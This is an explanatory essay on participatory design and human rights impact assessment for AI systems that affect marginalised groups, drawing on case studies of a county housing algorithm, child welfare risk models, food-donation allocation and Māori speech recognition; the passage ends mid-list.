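# Participatory design and human rights impact assessment for AI that affects marginalised groups

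## What are participatory design, human rights impact assessment and deliberation before design?

Participatory design, human rights impact assessment and deliberation before design are methods for finding out how a technology will affect people, and for changing or stopping it if the effects are bad. The roots of all three predate the current use of artificial intelligence.

Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or whom it will affect, and giving them some say over the result. It centres on what those people know and want. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured study of how an activity affects, or may affect, people's internationally recognised human rights. It covers whose rights are at risk and how badly, and includes measures to prevent or repair the damage. Deliberation before design is organised ethical discussion, held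 before anyone has specified a system, about whether it should be built, for what purpose and within what limits. This term is less settled than the other two and covers a family of practices more than a single procedure.

An AI deployment is an organisation's use of an AI system for a particular purpose on a particular group of people. If a city buys software and uses it to check benefit claims, the city is the deployer and the company that built the software is the provider. The same product can be harmless in one office and damaging in another, depending on whose files it processes, what staff do with the output and whether anybody can appeal. Marginalised groups, such as welfare claimants, refugees or ethnic minorities, are people who have less power to avoid or contest harm because of social, economic or legal arrangements.

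### Harms and rights impacts

A harm is a setback in someone's life, such as lost money, injury, humiliation or fear. Suppose a welfare office matches benefit claims against payroll records, and a software fault counts one month's wages twice. A claimant appears to earn too much, so the office stops her payment. She misses her rent, borrows from a relative and spends weeks on the phone. Anyone can describe these harms without mentioning the law.

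Describing a rights impact requires a standard to measure against. The United Nations' *Key concepts in the Guiding Principles* (2015) defines an adverse human rights impact as occurring when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. For the claimant, these are the rights to social security and an adequate standard of living. If the office gives her no reasons and no way to appeal, her right to a remedy is also at stake. If the double counting mostly affects people with foreign names, because employers spell those names in several ways, so is her right to non-discrimination. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) notes that a technical test may reveal a statistical bias, while human rights law helps determine whether that bias is prohibited or unlawful.

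Harms and rights impacts overlap, but either can occur without the other. If the office had pulled the claimant's bank statements for no good reason and found nothing, she would have lost no money and might never have known, yet the office would have intruded on her privacy. A payment that arrives a day late is a nuisance to most people, but it would be hard to argue that it breaches their rights.

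HRIA also uses a different baseline from other impact assessments. MacNaughton (2015), in *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, identifies measurement against human rights standards, instead of against the status quo, as the key difference. Software that gives claimants no reasons for its decisions makes nobody worse off if the old paper procedure gave none either, but it still falls short of the standard. Latonero and Agarwal point out that the standard also limits the trade-offs an assessor can make. On this view, faster payments for ten thousand claimants would not make up for wrongly cutting off fifty.

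### Where the methods came from

Participatory design grew out of trade union politics in Scandinavia. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union began its own research into the computer systems that employers used to plan and control work. *Scandinavian Design*, a first-hand history by Ehn, a researcher on two of the later projects, recounts that the first plan failed. Under that plan, researchers and union staff would study the systems while local unions at four workplaces acted as reference groups, but the union people could not apply the findings to their daily work. The project then reversed the roles, so the local unions chose the problems and the researchers assisted them. Its best-known result was a series of "data agreements", beginning with a local one in early 1974, then a national one in April 1975. The national agreement required management to inform employees' representatives,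 in language non-specialists could understand, before putting its decisions into effect, and to give them access to the system documentation.

The unions wanted this because they feared deskilling, loss of influence and damage to workers' health. At a railway repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, for example, management was introducing a planning system called ISA-KLAR, which broke repair work into timed steps as small as removing a cotter pin. Union representatives sat on management's project groups, but how to plan the work in future was never on the agenda. In 1976 the union set up its own investigation, with 14 participants and help from DEMOS, a research project that worked with Swedish unions. The group concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until there was an agreement on its design and use, and management officially accepted this. A later project, UTOPIA, began in 1981 and designed new tools.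 Its designers first tried to communicate with graphic workers through descriptions of data flows. When that failed, the workers laid out newspaper pages on mock-ups.

These workers had union support and, from 1977, a Swedish law that obliged employers to negotiate over major changes, though employers could still make the final decision if talks broke down. Participatory design in the US had less union and legal backing. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that large US corporations took it up in the 1970s and 1980s to improve office products and save time and cost, and that participants did not need to benefit. Participation reached AI much later, partly because researchers, civil society groups and regulators pressed for it after problematic uses in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues,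 2023) still defines participatory design by its aim of challenging power structures, which separates it from ordinary user research. But welfare claimants rarely have anything like the Norwegian metalworkers' agreement, and it is unclear how much of the method would work without one.

HRIA grew out of environmental impact assessment, which developed in the 1960s, and social impact assessment, which soon followed. In 1979 the UN Secretary-General suggested a "human rights impact statement" for development projects, modelled on environmental impact assessment. Lawrence Gostin and Jonathan Mann published a method for assessing public health policies' effects on human rights in 1994, but according to MacNaughton, the idea received serious attention only after 2000.

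Its present form in business owes much to the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June of that year. The principles rest on three types of duty:

- States must protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, legislation, regulation and the courts.
- Companies should respect human rights, which means that they avoid infringing them and address the adverse impacts in which they are involved.
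- People whose rights a business has harmed should have access to an effective remedy, in court or through another complaints procedure. States and companies both have a part in providing it.

In the benefits example, the welfare office is part of the state, and it keeps its human rights obligations even if it outsources the checking. The software supplier has its own responsibility to respect the claimant's rights. The claimant needs somewhere to take her complaint.

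The principles set an expectation that companies will carry out "human rights due diligence", but they create no new international law. Due diligence means assessing their impacts, acting on the findings, tracking the results and telling people outside the company what they have done. An HRIA is one way to assess impacts, though Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues (2020) note in *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox* that the principles do not necessarily require one. The EU has since written a form of HRIA into law. Article 27 of its AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

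Deliberation before design has no founding project. The oldest of its roots covered here is technology assessment, which tries to study a technology's consequences in time for public policy to respond. In the *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, the U.S. Congress set up an office to give it early indications of the probable good and bad effects of new technology. The office also had to identify alternative technical methods and alternative programmes for reaching the same goal. For a benefits agency, that would mean comparing the proposed software with other software, and also with hiring more caseworkers or simplifying the rules. The office could only advise, and Congress meant to use its findings as one factor among others. Only congressional committees, the office's board and its director could start an assessment, so the people a technology would affect could not.

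A second root is value sensitive design. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, describes it as an approach that accounts for human values throughout the design process, combining conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, by Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), says it began in the mid-1990s and lists the analysis of direct and indirect stakeholders among its methods. In a welfare office, the caseworker using the system is a direct stakeholder, and the claimant whose file it displays is an indirect one. Most of this work presupposes a technology to design, but the conceptual part, which includes working out whose values are involved and where they conflict, can start before there is one. Responsible innovation, a more recent movement in research policy, also demands that scientists and funders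 examine the purposes of their work while they can still change its direction.

### From first idea to system in use

Laid out along the life of a project, the methods fit roughly as follows.

| Stage | What is still open | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | Whether to build anything, and for what purpose | Deliberation before design; a first HRIA |
| Specification and contract | Which data to use, which decisions to automate, who checks the output | Participatory design; HRIA |
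| Building and testing | Error thresholds, screens, letters, appeal routes | Participatory design |
| Launch | Timing, scale, safeguards | HRIA, repeated |
| Use | Corrections, compensation, withdrawal | HRIA, repeated; participatory redesign |

In practice these approaches overlap. The Örebro repair workers took part in the design process and ended up demanding a halt, which is an answer to "should this be built?" An HRIA can also lead to a decision not to build if it comes early enough for the organisation to abandon the plan. Under the United Nations principles, companies should begin due diligence as early as possible, because contract terms can already raise or lower the risk, and should assess again before a launch or major change and periodically after that.

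Götzmann and colleagues report that HRIAs of business activities usually take place once the activities are under way. MacNaughton, following the health researcher John Kemm, treats impact assessment as prospective by definition, so a later study would count as monitoring or evaluation. A late assessor can examine real errors and complaints, but by then the deployer has signed contracts and trained its staff, and some claimants have already lost their payments. An early assessor has to rely on prediction, but works while it is still easy to reject the system.

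### Why marginalised groups are the hard case

Members of marginalised groups are often missing from the records developers use to train and test a system, and from the teams that design it. Birhane and colleagues characterise current AI development as technically focused, "representationally imbalanced" and non-participatory, and argue that AI often disproportionately harms marginalised communities. A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If a benefits system handles 10,000 claims, 200 of them from refugees, and gets 2% of the other claims wrong but 20% of the refugees', its overall error rate is about 2.4%. A bias test, which statistically compares errors or decisions across groups, would reveal the gap, but only if the office can tell which claimants are refugees.

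The same error also harms some people more than others. A claimant who goes a month without payment may lose her home if she has no savings. A refugee may also worry that the immigration authorities will learn she is suspected of fraud. Error rates don't measure these differences, even when a bias test breaks them down by group. HRIA partly accounts for them, because assessors weigh the severity of an impact as well as its frequency.

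The United Nations principles list the obstacles that keep people from using a complaints procedure: not knowing that it exists, language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisal. Going to court costs more and requires finding a lawyer, which can be difficult, and marginalised people often face additional barriers there. These obstacles make it harder to get a remedy, and they also make complaints less reliable as evidence. Companies can look for patterns in complaints to find systemic faults, but if the people with the most to lose complain least, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that a system works well.

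All three methods can miss some of the people a system will affect. A design workshop tends to attract people with free time and some trust in the organiser, and deliberation before design takes place when the people affected may not have heard of the system. Human rights assessors can miss people even on a long visit. Götzmann and colleagues describe the assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin mine in Guatemala, whose team held 189 individual interviews, along with group sessions, over eight months. The team learned only in May and June 2009, near the end of that period, that certain groups were underrepresented, and it went back through local contacts for eight more days of interviews. When the Danish Institute for Human Rights carried out assessments with Nestlé, the fieldwork typically took two to three weeks in each country, which left much less time to notice who was absent.

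## How does participatory design bring harms to light?

The organisers of a participatory process usually work out whom a system affects, recruit and pay some of those people, explain the system to them and ask about their experience. They then turn the answers into design requirements, test a prototype and report back. Several of the AI projects below stop once researchers have recorded what people said, and leave others to act on it.

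A US county's system for allocating housing shows what the steps can reveal. The county has room for fewer than half of its homeless people. It used to set priorities with a questionnaire that asked, for instance, whether applicants had exchanged sex for money. It worried that such questions produced unreliable answers and made people relive bad experiences, so it switched to an algorithm that draws on government records. The algorithm estimates how likely a person who stays homeless for another 12 months is to have more than four emergency room visits, a publicly funded psychiatric stay or a jail booking. Staff use the resulting score, from 1 to 10, to assign the person to a waiting list.

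In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked 21 people about the algorithm, which had been running for over two years. Twelve were or had been homeless, five worked for non-profit service providers and four worked for the county.

### Finding and recruiting the people affected

Listing the affected people can expose a harm by itself, because some of them never enter the system. One medical provider told Kuo and colleagues to worry about "who's not in the waiting room". Some homeless people distrust the county too much to apply, and others are in no condition to provide the proof of homelessness that the application requires. A bias test on the applicants' scores would miss both groups.

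The researchers recruited homeless participants through county workers and service providers who already knew them. They offered a choice of meeting places and paid $60 for a session that lasted 108 minutes on average, or about $33 an hour. This is a sensible way to find people without fixed addresses, but people who avoid all outreach workers would be hard to reach this way. Hossain and Ahmed (2021), in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, suggest that trusted activists can stand in where language or other barriers keep community members away. These activists can pass on complaints that people have already voiced, but probably not those they have kept to themselves.

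Recruitment also reveals distrust. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes seven workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents whom a child welfare agency had investigated. They discussed predictive risk models, which US agencies use to help make decisions such as which families to investigate. The researchers had told everyone that they worked independently of any agency, but one participant still speculated that the models' inventors were behind the study and wanted to rehearse their answers to critics. People who suspect this may hold back in a workshop, and they have more reason to do so in front of a caseworker.

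### Explaining the system without jargon

Hossain and Ahmed argue that whether designers can explain AI to participants depends on the model. With a "nearest neighbours" model, a designer can show a participant the similar past cases that produced a decision. Other models are harder to explain. Hossain and Ahmed are responding to an argument, which they take from Bratteteig and Verne, that participation can't work for AI because nobody can explain the technology to participants. Bratteteig and Verne point out that even the designers of a neural network cannot foresee its effects.

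The housing study suggests instead that people can judge most of the choices around a model without understanding its maths. Kuo and colleagues split the system into eight parts: the problem it addresses, its task, data, model definition, training, testing, deployment and feedback. They drew a short comic for each part, based on the county's long technical reports, and checked with the county that the comics were accurate.

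Explaining the system revealed how little its operators knew about it. County workers ran the algorithm every day without knowing how it weighed the records, and one said the developers had told her supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". Workers who cannot explain a score can only pass it on, which leaves the applicant with nothing specific to dispute. One woman learned from the comics that her score depended on the county's records. Her situation had changed since they were made, and she had once phoned the county to update them but could not get through. After the session, she planned to try again with new medical documents.

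### Drawing out experience

Each comic opened with a few panels that set up a design choice, followed by a blank panel where participants said what they would do. The researchers revealed the last panel, which showed what the county had done, only after participants had answered, so that it could not steer their first response. The main character had no stated gender, and participants could talk about the character when they did not want to talk about themselves.

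The researchers met people one at a time, because a homeless person might not speak freely in front of county staff. They carried anonymous comments from one session to the next, so the groups could still respond to each other.

Most of the concerns raised were about proxies. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the designers want to know. Here, emergency room visits stand in for danger on the street. County workers expected that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold, and those visits can make them look more at risk than they are. In other cases, the records can make people look less vulnerable than they are. One worker described somebody who goes every week and then stops because he has moved out into a tent. His health has probably got worse, but his record looks better. Free clinics and street medical teams often keep no records that the county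 can use, and people hiding from a violent partner may give false details. One man told the researchers that he had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times.

A service provider went further, arguing that the algorithm might be measuring expense to institutions more than harm to people, because psychiatric stays and the other predicted outcomes cost public bodies money.

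The developers had the counts but not the reasons behind them, which participants supplied. Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common each error is, and the study did not compare the stories with the county's records. But the stories can help an analyst decide what to investigate. For example, the county could check whether people whose hospital visits suddenly stop fare worse than their scores predict. Participants also disagreed about race. A service provider thought that a system that ignored race could not be equitable, while several homeless participants wanted it left out.

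Workshops let people build on each other's accounts but give them less privacy. Stapleton and colleagues held theirs by video call, with four to seven people in each, and reserved two for parents. They spent ten minutes explaining risk models with diagrams, an hour on three open questions and twenty minutes on a design exercise in which everyone wrote down at least four ideas.

The parents and caseworkers described a fear that keeps families from seeking help. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. Some risk models use records of public benefits or health services, so a family that asks for support may add to the data that marks it as risky. Participants said that communities hide their struggles for this reason. This would be difficult to discover from the agency's own data, where a family that stays away looks much like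 one without problems.

Participants also read the data differently from the developers. If an agency has opened six cases on a family, a risk model uses that as information about the parents. The head of a private child welfare agency, who had grown up in foster care, took it to mean that the child welfare system had failed six times to help the family.

Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. The researchers recruited participants through existing contacts and a parents' organisation, and included few former foster children, so I would not read these numbers as the opinion of affected families in general, and I find the reasons people gave more useful.

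Joint problem mapping starts earlier, before anyone settles on a tool. Designers and affected people describe a problem together, including its causes and where a tool might help. Birhane and colleagues list joint problem formulation among the participatory methods for AI. It can expose the harm of a system that solves the wrong problem. In the benefits office from the previous section, for example, claimants might trace the wrongly stopped payments to mistakes in employers' payroll records, which better matching software would not fix.

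Two of the three questions in the child welfare workshops did not mention software. The first asked what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve. Participants proposed smaller caseloads, better training and money paid directly to families. They also suggested using the technology instead to tell teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when a report was unnecessary. In the housing study, the comic about the problem came last, because the algorithm was already running and people could discuss its purpose better once they understood it. Some participants then rejected ranking people for housing altogether.

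In scenario exercises, people imagine a technology that may not exist yet. For *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) drew on Detroit's food sovereignty movement, which seeks community control over food. They used illustrated workbooks in speculative workshops on how technology might affect that aim. They criticise current governance as mostly top-down and reactive, leaving marginalised communities little power to address harms until after they occur. A scenario can bring out a fear or a conflict of values before anyone has spent money on a system. Unlike the housing comics, it cannot reveal a wrong proxy in a particular dataset, because there is no dataset yet.

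### Turning answers into requirements

A complaint still has to become an instruction that a designer can follow. In response to the worker's remark that a drop in hospital visits can mean danger, one designer might have the software flag sudden drops for a caseworker, while another might remove hospital visits from the model. The worker may never learn which option the designer chose.

The participants in the housing study asked for written accounts of people's circumstances alongside the numbers, and for trained workers with the authority to overrule a score. The county had a way to request an exception, but it depended on individual workers pushing for it. One worker had to fight for a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored a three.

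Another approach is to let participants build the rule themselves by comparing cases. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The study began with 23 participants drawn from staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors. The researchers paid them $10 an hour and spread the individual sessions over a year. Fifteen participants completed them all.

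Each participant saw pairs of possible recipients and picked the one that should get a donation, 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed on eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. From these choices the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. In its simplest form, a person's score for a recipient is

score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + … + (weight 8 × factor 8)

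The method assumes that a person's judgement varies around this score, so they usually pick the recipient with the higher score, and do so more often when the gap between scores is wider. A computer then searches for the weights that best fit the person's choices.

Participants also wrote their own points systems by hand and later chose between these and the models that the computer had learned. Ten of the 15 preferred the learned model. The format of the question seems to have affected their answers. One staff member's choices between pairs reflected daily worries such as travel time, while her handwritten rules favoured poorer areas. She kept the model that matched her daily practice. If she had only written rules, the designers would have got a different picture of her priorities.

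When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the models vote using the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points per vote, a second place one and a third place none. Participants thought the groups should not have equal power, and on average gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. In the invented example below, everyone within a group agrees.

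| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 111 | 143 | 46 |

Pantry B ranks first, although the staff prefer A and have almost half the votes. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients with an explanation and makes the final choice.

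The models showed staff that some volunteers gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and one employee wondered whether she had only been hearing from the drivers who complained. The staff also found that they disagreed among themselves about whether larger or mid-sized organisations should come first.

Ranking cases can reveal whose needs a rule neglects, but only in terms of the factors on the list. It helps that the researchers drew their list from earlier interviews, but a participant comparing two pantries still cannot answer that the food should go somewhere else. Kuo and colleagues similarly criticise methods that accept only input a computer can process. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that pantry clients generally knew nothing about the delivery process and that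 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so pantry staff represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white.

### Testing a prototype

The researchers tested the food model on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives everything. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the model. The half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of the donations under the dispatchers and about 20% under the model. With the model, the typical recipient was in a somewhat poorer area, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

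So fairer distribution did not require longer drives, at least in the simulation. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted, but a real pantry may also turn a delivery down or fail to answer the phone. This may explain some of the dispatchers' apparent favouritism.

Hossain and Ahmed discuss a more general objection to short tests, that participants cannot evaluate an AI design within a project's time frame because its effects only appear in use. They agree that groups should discuss possible futures, and they propose involving participants throughout development, in alliance with managers who can approve or block a model. They had not yet tested this proposal.

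Community experts can find faults in the tests used to evaluate AI. Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, New Zealand, builds speech recognition for the Māori language at the request of its elders. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes how the station's language experts examined FLEURS, a popular multilingual speech test, as if they were marking a student's work. The Māori part consisted of sentences translated from Wikipedia. It contained beginners' grammar mistakes and misplaced accents, and described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. It appeared to have only four speakers, two of whom had poor pronunciation. A recogniser that did well on this test could still work poorly for the people it was meant for, and the errors could spread to learners of a language that is recovering from more than a century of attempts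 to replace it with English.

Te Hiku made its own test from conversations, interviews and community meetings involving 37 speakers. Four of them were native speakers born before 1930, whose way of speaking the community most wants to restore. As Te Hiku's recogniser improved on these older voices, its results on FLEURS, the standard test, got worse. A developer who relied on FLEURS would have concluded that the recogniser was getting worse.

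### Reporting back, and whether the system changed

Reporting back means telling participants what became of their contributions and giving them a chance to object. In the county with the housing algorithm, this step had broken down. Service providers used to discuss the old questionnaire with the county at least once a year. Before the algorithm's launch there were some focus groups and information sessions, but providers and county workers recalled no follow-up. They lost a regular way to report mistakes just as the decisions became harder to understand.

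Kuo and colleagues checked their interpretation of quotes with the participants, and some service providers later contacted the county to press for improvements. The study reports no change to the algorithm.

The child welfare study reports no change to any deployed model either. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use predictive risk models at all, but acknowledged that agencies had no reason to listen to them. They contrast their position with that of earlier researchers who worked with an agency and so had a better chance of influencing the design. That agency had already decided to have a model, so the researchers did not ask participants whether it should exist. Stapleton and colleagues could ask this because they worked independently.

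Lee's team had tested its food donation model only on past data and named deployment as the next step. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a later tool that 412 Food Rescue and other organisations use, and traces its beginnings to research with Lee. The tool screens out recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, and ranks others higher if they are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. It leaves out local food insecurity because the data has geographical gaps. The account does not mention voting by participants' models, and it includes a dispatcher's praise but no figures on who now gets the food. The tool seems to keep some of the participants' priorities, but it omits the measures of poverty and food access that they had weighed.

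Te Hiku Media controlled the system in which it found faults, so it could correct them directly. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that the station collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, built the first Māori speech recogniser and used it to transcribe native speakers' recordings faster. According to a University of Cambridge talk abstract, others can apply to use the data under a licence that formalises the community's own customs of guardianship. Duncan and colleagues report that the system's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, later fell from 27% to 10%. The station is now building a platform that smaller Indigenous communities can use to make their own tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

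Even with community control, Te Hiku had to choose which speakers to prioritise. It put older native speakers first and accepted slightly weaker results for younger first-language speakers and for speech that mixes Māori with English. Its test also leans towards the far-north dialect, and ten of the thirteen speakers in the mixed-language part are men. The station plans to add more dialects.

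## Who takes part, and how much can they change?

Few participants in AI projects have as much control as Te Hiku Media. Delgado and colleagues distinguish four levels of influence, drawing on nine traditions of participation, including participatory design and several theories of democracy.

### Four levels of influence

At the lowest level, consultation, people say what they want and the designers decide what to do about it. The county's focus groups on its housing algorithm were consultation. At the next level, inclusion, participants discuss options that somebody else has defined. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) counts red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, as inclusion when the outsiders also discuss their findings with the developers, who still decide what to change.

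In collaboration, participants help create the options. Suresh and colleagues see signs of this in UbuntuAI, an exploratory project in which African artists add their work to a shared dataset that others can license. The project includes a scheme for paying the artists.

Ownership means that participants also control the process, including which questions to address and how to make decisions. Masakhane, a network that builds machine translation for African languages, seems to come close. Birhane and colleagues report that more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online. Members voted on meeting agendas and had no fixed roles, so the same person might collect text, build a model and judge its output. They produced 46 translation benchmarks, including ones from English into 39 African languages.

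Delgado and colleagues look separately at why a project wants participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part and in what form, so a single project can sit at several levels. In the food donation study, participants had real power to decide how much each group's vote should count, but the researchers had drawn up the list of factors. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

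### What happens in practice

To see which levels were common, Delgado and colleagues collected 80 research papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. The table gives their main counts.

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Had its leaders choose the participants | 74 |
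| Collected preferences or values, for example by survey, interview or role play | 68 |
| Went back to the same participants | 18 |
| Involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took participants' input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Found participants through an established relationship with a community | 6 |
| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |
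| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

Most of this is consultation. But the zero in the last row is partly due to how the papers were selected. Delgado and colleagues only included papers about designing an AI system, so a project whose participants had persuaded the team not to use AI would probably not have qualified.

Many interviewees had wanted to do more and blamed deadlines, funding and management targets. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was still better than nothing.

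Research papers provide little information about ordinary commercial development. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares commercial practice with official advice, using 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision power, but only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar motive, which the survey worded as assigning agency to the people a system affects. The most common motive, at 58%, was to understand stakeholders' needs, and the interviews suggest that this usually meant customers' needs.

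Of the practitioners, 32% said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any of those people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. The researchers also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group that they expected to affect, and found no significant difference. Only about five of the 130 practitioners had involved the general public, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The wide gap between the percentages is better evidence that practitioners leave out groups they expect to affect.

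One interviewee identified serious risks to a vulnerable group but found that management cared only about the bad press. Most of the survey respondents came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and the participants were mostly male and based in the UK. Kallina and colleagues suspect that their invitation attracted people who already favoured stakeholder involvement. If so, practice elsewhere is probably worse.

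For *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) searched the main computing library for articles from January 2019 to July 2025 that mentioned participatory AI and had both "design" and "justice" in the abstract. They kept 26 of the 202 articles they found. Eighteen of the 26 dealt with the stage at which a team defines the problem, much earlier than the commercial developers tended to involve anyone. But the search favoured authors who care about justice, and many of the articles offer frameworks instead of fieldwork, so the early timing partly reflects what researchers recommend. Only eight articles included a statement of how the authors' backgrounds might have shaped the work.

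Even here, participants seldom came from organisations that communities run themselves. One exception was a coalition of San Diego residents formed to demand a say over the city's "smart" streetlights. Lupetti and colleagues consider such groups essential because they can contest, refuse and negotiate. Someone a researcher invites to a single workshop can also object, but has little bargaining power.

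### What keeps influence low

Designers often consult stand-ins instead of the people affected. In the projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, teachers stood in for children, actors played patients, and a technology company asked its own employees to represent groups they resembled. One researcher relied on policymakers who could "somehow summarize whatever the affected users are saying". There can be good reasons for using stand-ins. Young children cannot legally make some decisions, and an advocate who has handled hundreds of cases may notice a pattern that no single claimant could see.

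But advocates know the people who come to them better than those who don't, and they have opinions of their own. In the housing study, a service provider disagreed with several homeless participants about whether the algorithm should consider race. If the provider had spoken for them, the researchers would have recorded the opposite of what these participants thought.

A statistical model of someone's preferences also stands in for that person, and it can go out of date. One interviewee in the study by Delgado and colleagues found that participants' priorities had changed by the end of the exercise meant to record them.

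Unpaid labour is a problem both in design workshops and outside them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that people already do work for AI systems that they haven't agreed to, such as when they label pictures to prove that they are human. Other workers get some pay but little credit. Birhane and colleagues report that over 49,000 people in 167 countries checked the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset that helped to start the current wave of AI, and that researchers often fail to mention such contributors when they publish. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out and pay those who agree. Pay also affects who comes to a design workshop, since a claimant with two jobs is less likely to give up an unpaid evening than someone with a pension.

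Workers can organise around these problems themselves. *Participatory AI & Social Justice* (Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynamo, a website for people who do small online tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In six months 470 of them registered, and one of their campaigns produced guidelines on fair pay and privacy for the academics who hire them.

For people with insecure legal status, taking part can be dangerous. An asylum seeker who explains how a benefits system misread her file may also reveal where she lives, who employs her or that she once gave a different account. If a public body hosts the session, she cannot know who will read the notes. None of the three studies above counted how many people stay away for this reason, and counting them would be difficult because they don't reply to invitations. Organisers can meet people individually, avoid recording names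 or immigration status and keep officials out of the room. Birhane and colleagues accept that safe participation sometimes requires excluding others. Where taking part is still too risky, an advocate may have to speak instead, with the drawbacks described above.

Communities can tire of taking part when researchers keep asking them for help. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues describe the time, money and emotional strain that participation demands of both participants and researchers. Suresh and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to imagine distant technologies can frustrate them, and suggest starting from harms they are experiencing now. Long projects also tend to depend on grants, and a community may be left with nothing when the funding ends. The higher levels of influence take the most time. One interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean having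 participants in the office for every decision, as if "they don't have a life to live". This is an exaggeration, since Masakhane's members managed without that arrangement, but owning a project is still a lot of work.

Developers also tend to involve outsiders late. Eight of the ten people whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that most of this work happened towards the end, once there was something to show. In the survey, the most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%). At that stage a participant can get a confusing screen changed, but the system's purpose is usually settled. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. But people also find it harder to criticise something they cannot see, so a single session will miss something whether it is held early or late. The homeless participants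 could be so specific about the housing algorithm because it was already in use.

### Models with too many uses

All these obstacles are worse when nobody knows whom a system will affect. A benefits office can at least list its claimants and caseworkers. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 that other organisations adapt, cannot make such a list, because the same model may be used in a hospital, a bank and a classroom.

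Suresh and colleagues argue that this puts a "participatory ceiling" on how far affected communities can shape the model itself. One reason is that large companies own most of these models and have little incentive to share control, especially if the law does not hold them liable for what their customers do. The other is that participation depends on knowledge of a particular place or activity, while the model is supposed to work everywhere. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but would find it harder to say whether "being respectful" matters more in general than "conveying clear intentions".

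A review of the ways developers had sought outside input found that most were consultation or inclusion. In the most common method, paid raters compare two of a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. The raters do not choose what the model is for or what other data goes into it.

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI went further by letting about 1,000 US adults vote on principles for a model and propose their own. The company kept principles with broad agreement and dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether a model should put the individual or the common good first. Although this is a reasonable way to find common ground, it works poorly for hearing from small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a representative sample of 1,000, and a principle that matters only to them would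 have little chance of reaching broad agreement.

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation closer to the uses. Their scheme has three layers:

- The foundation is the general model, whose developer should remain open to demands from the other layers.
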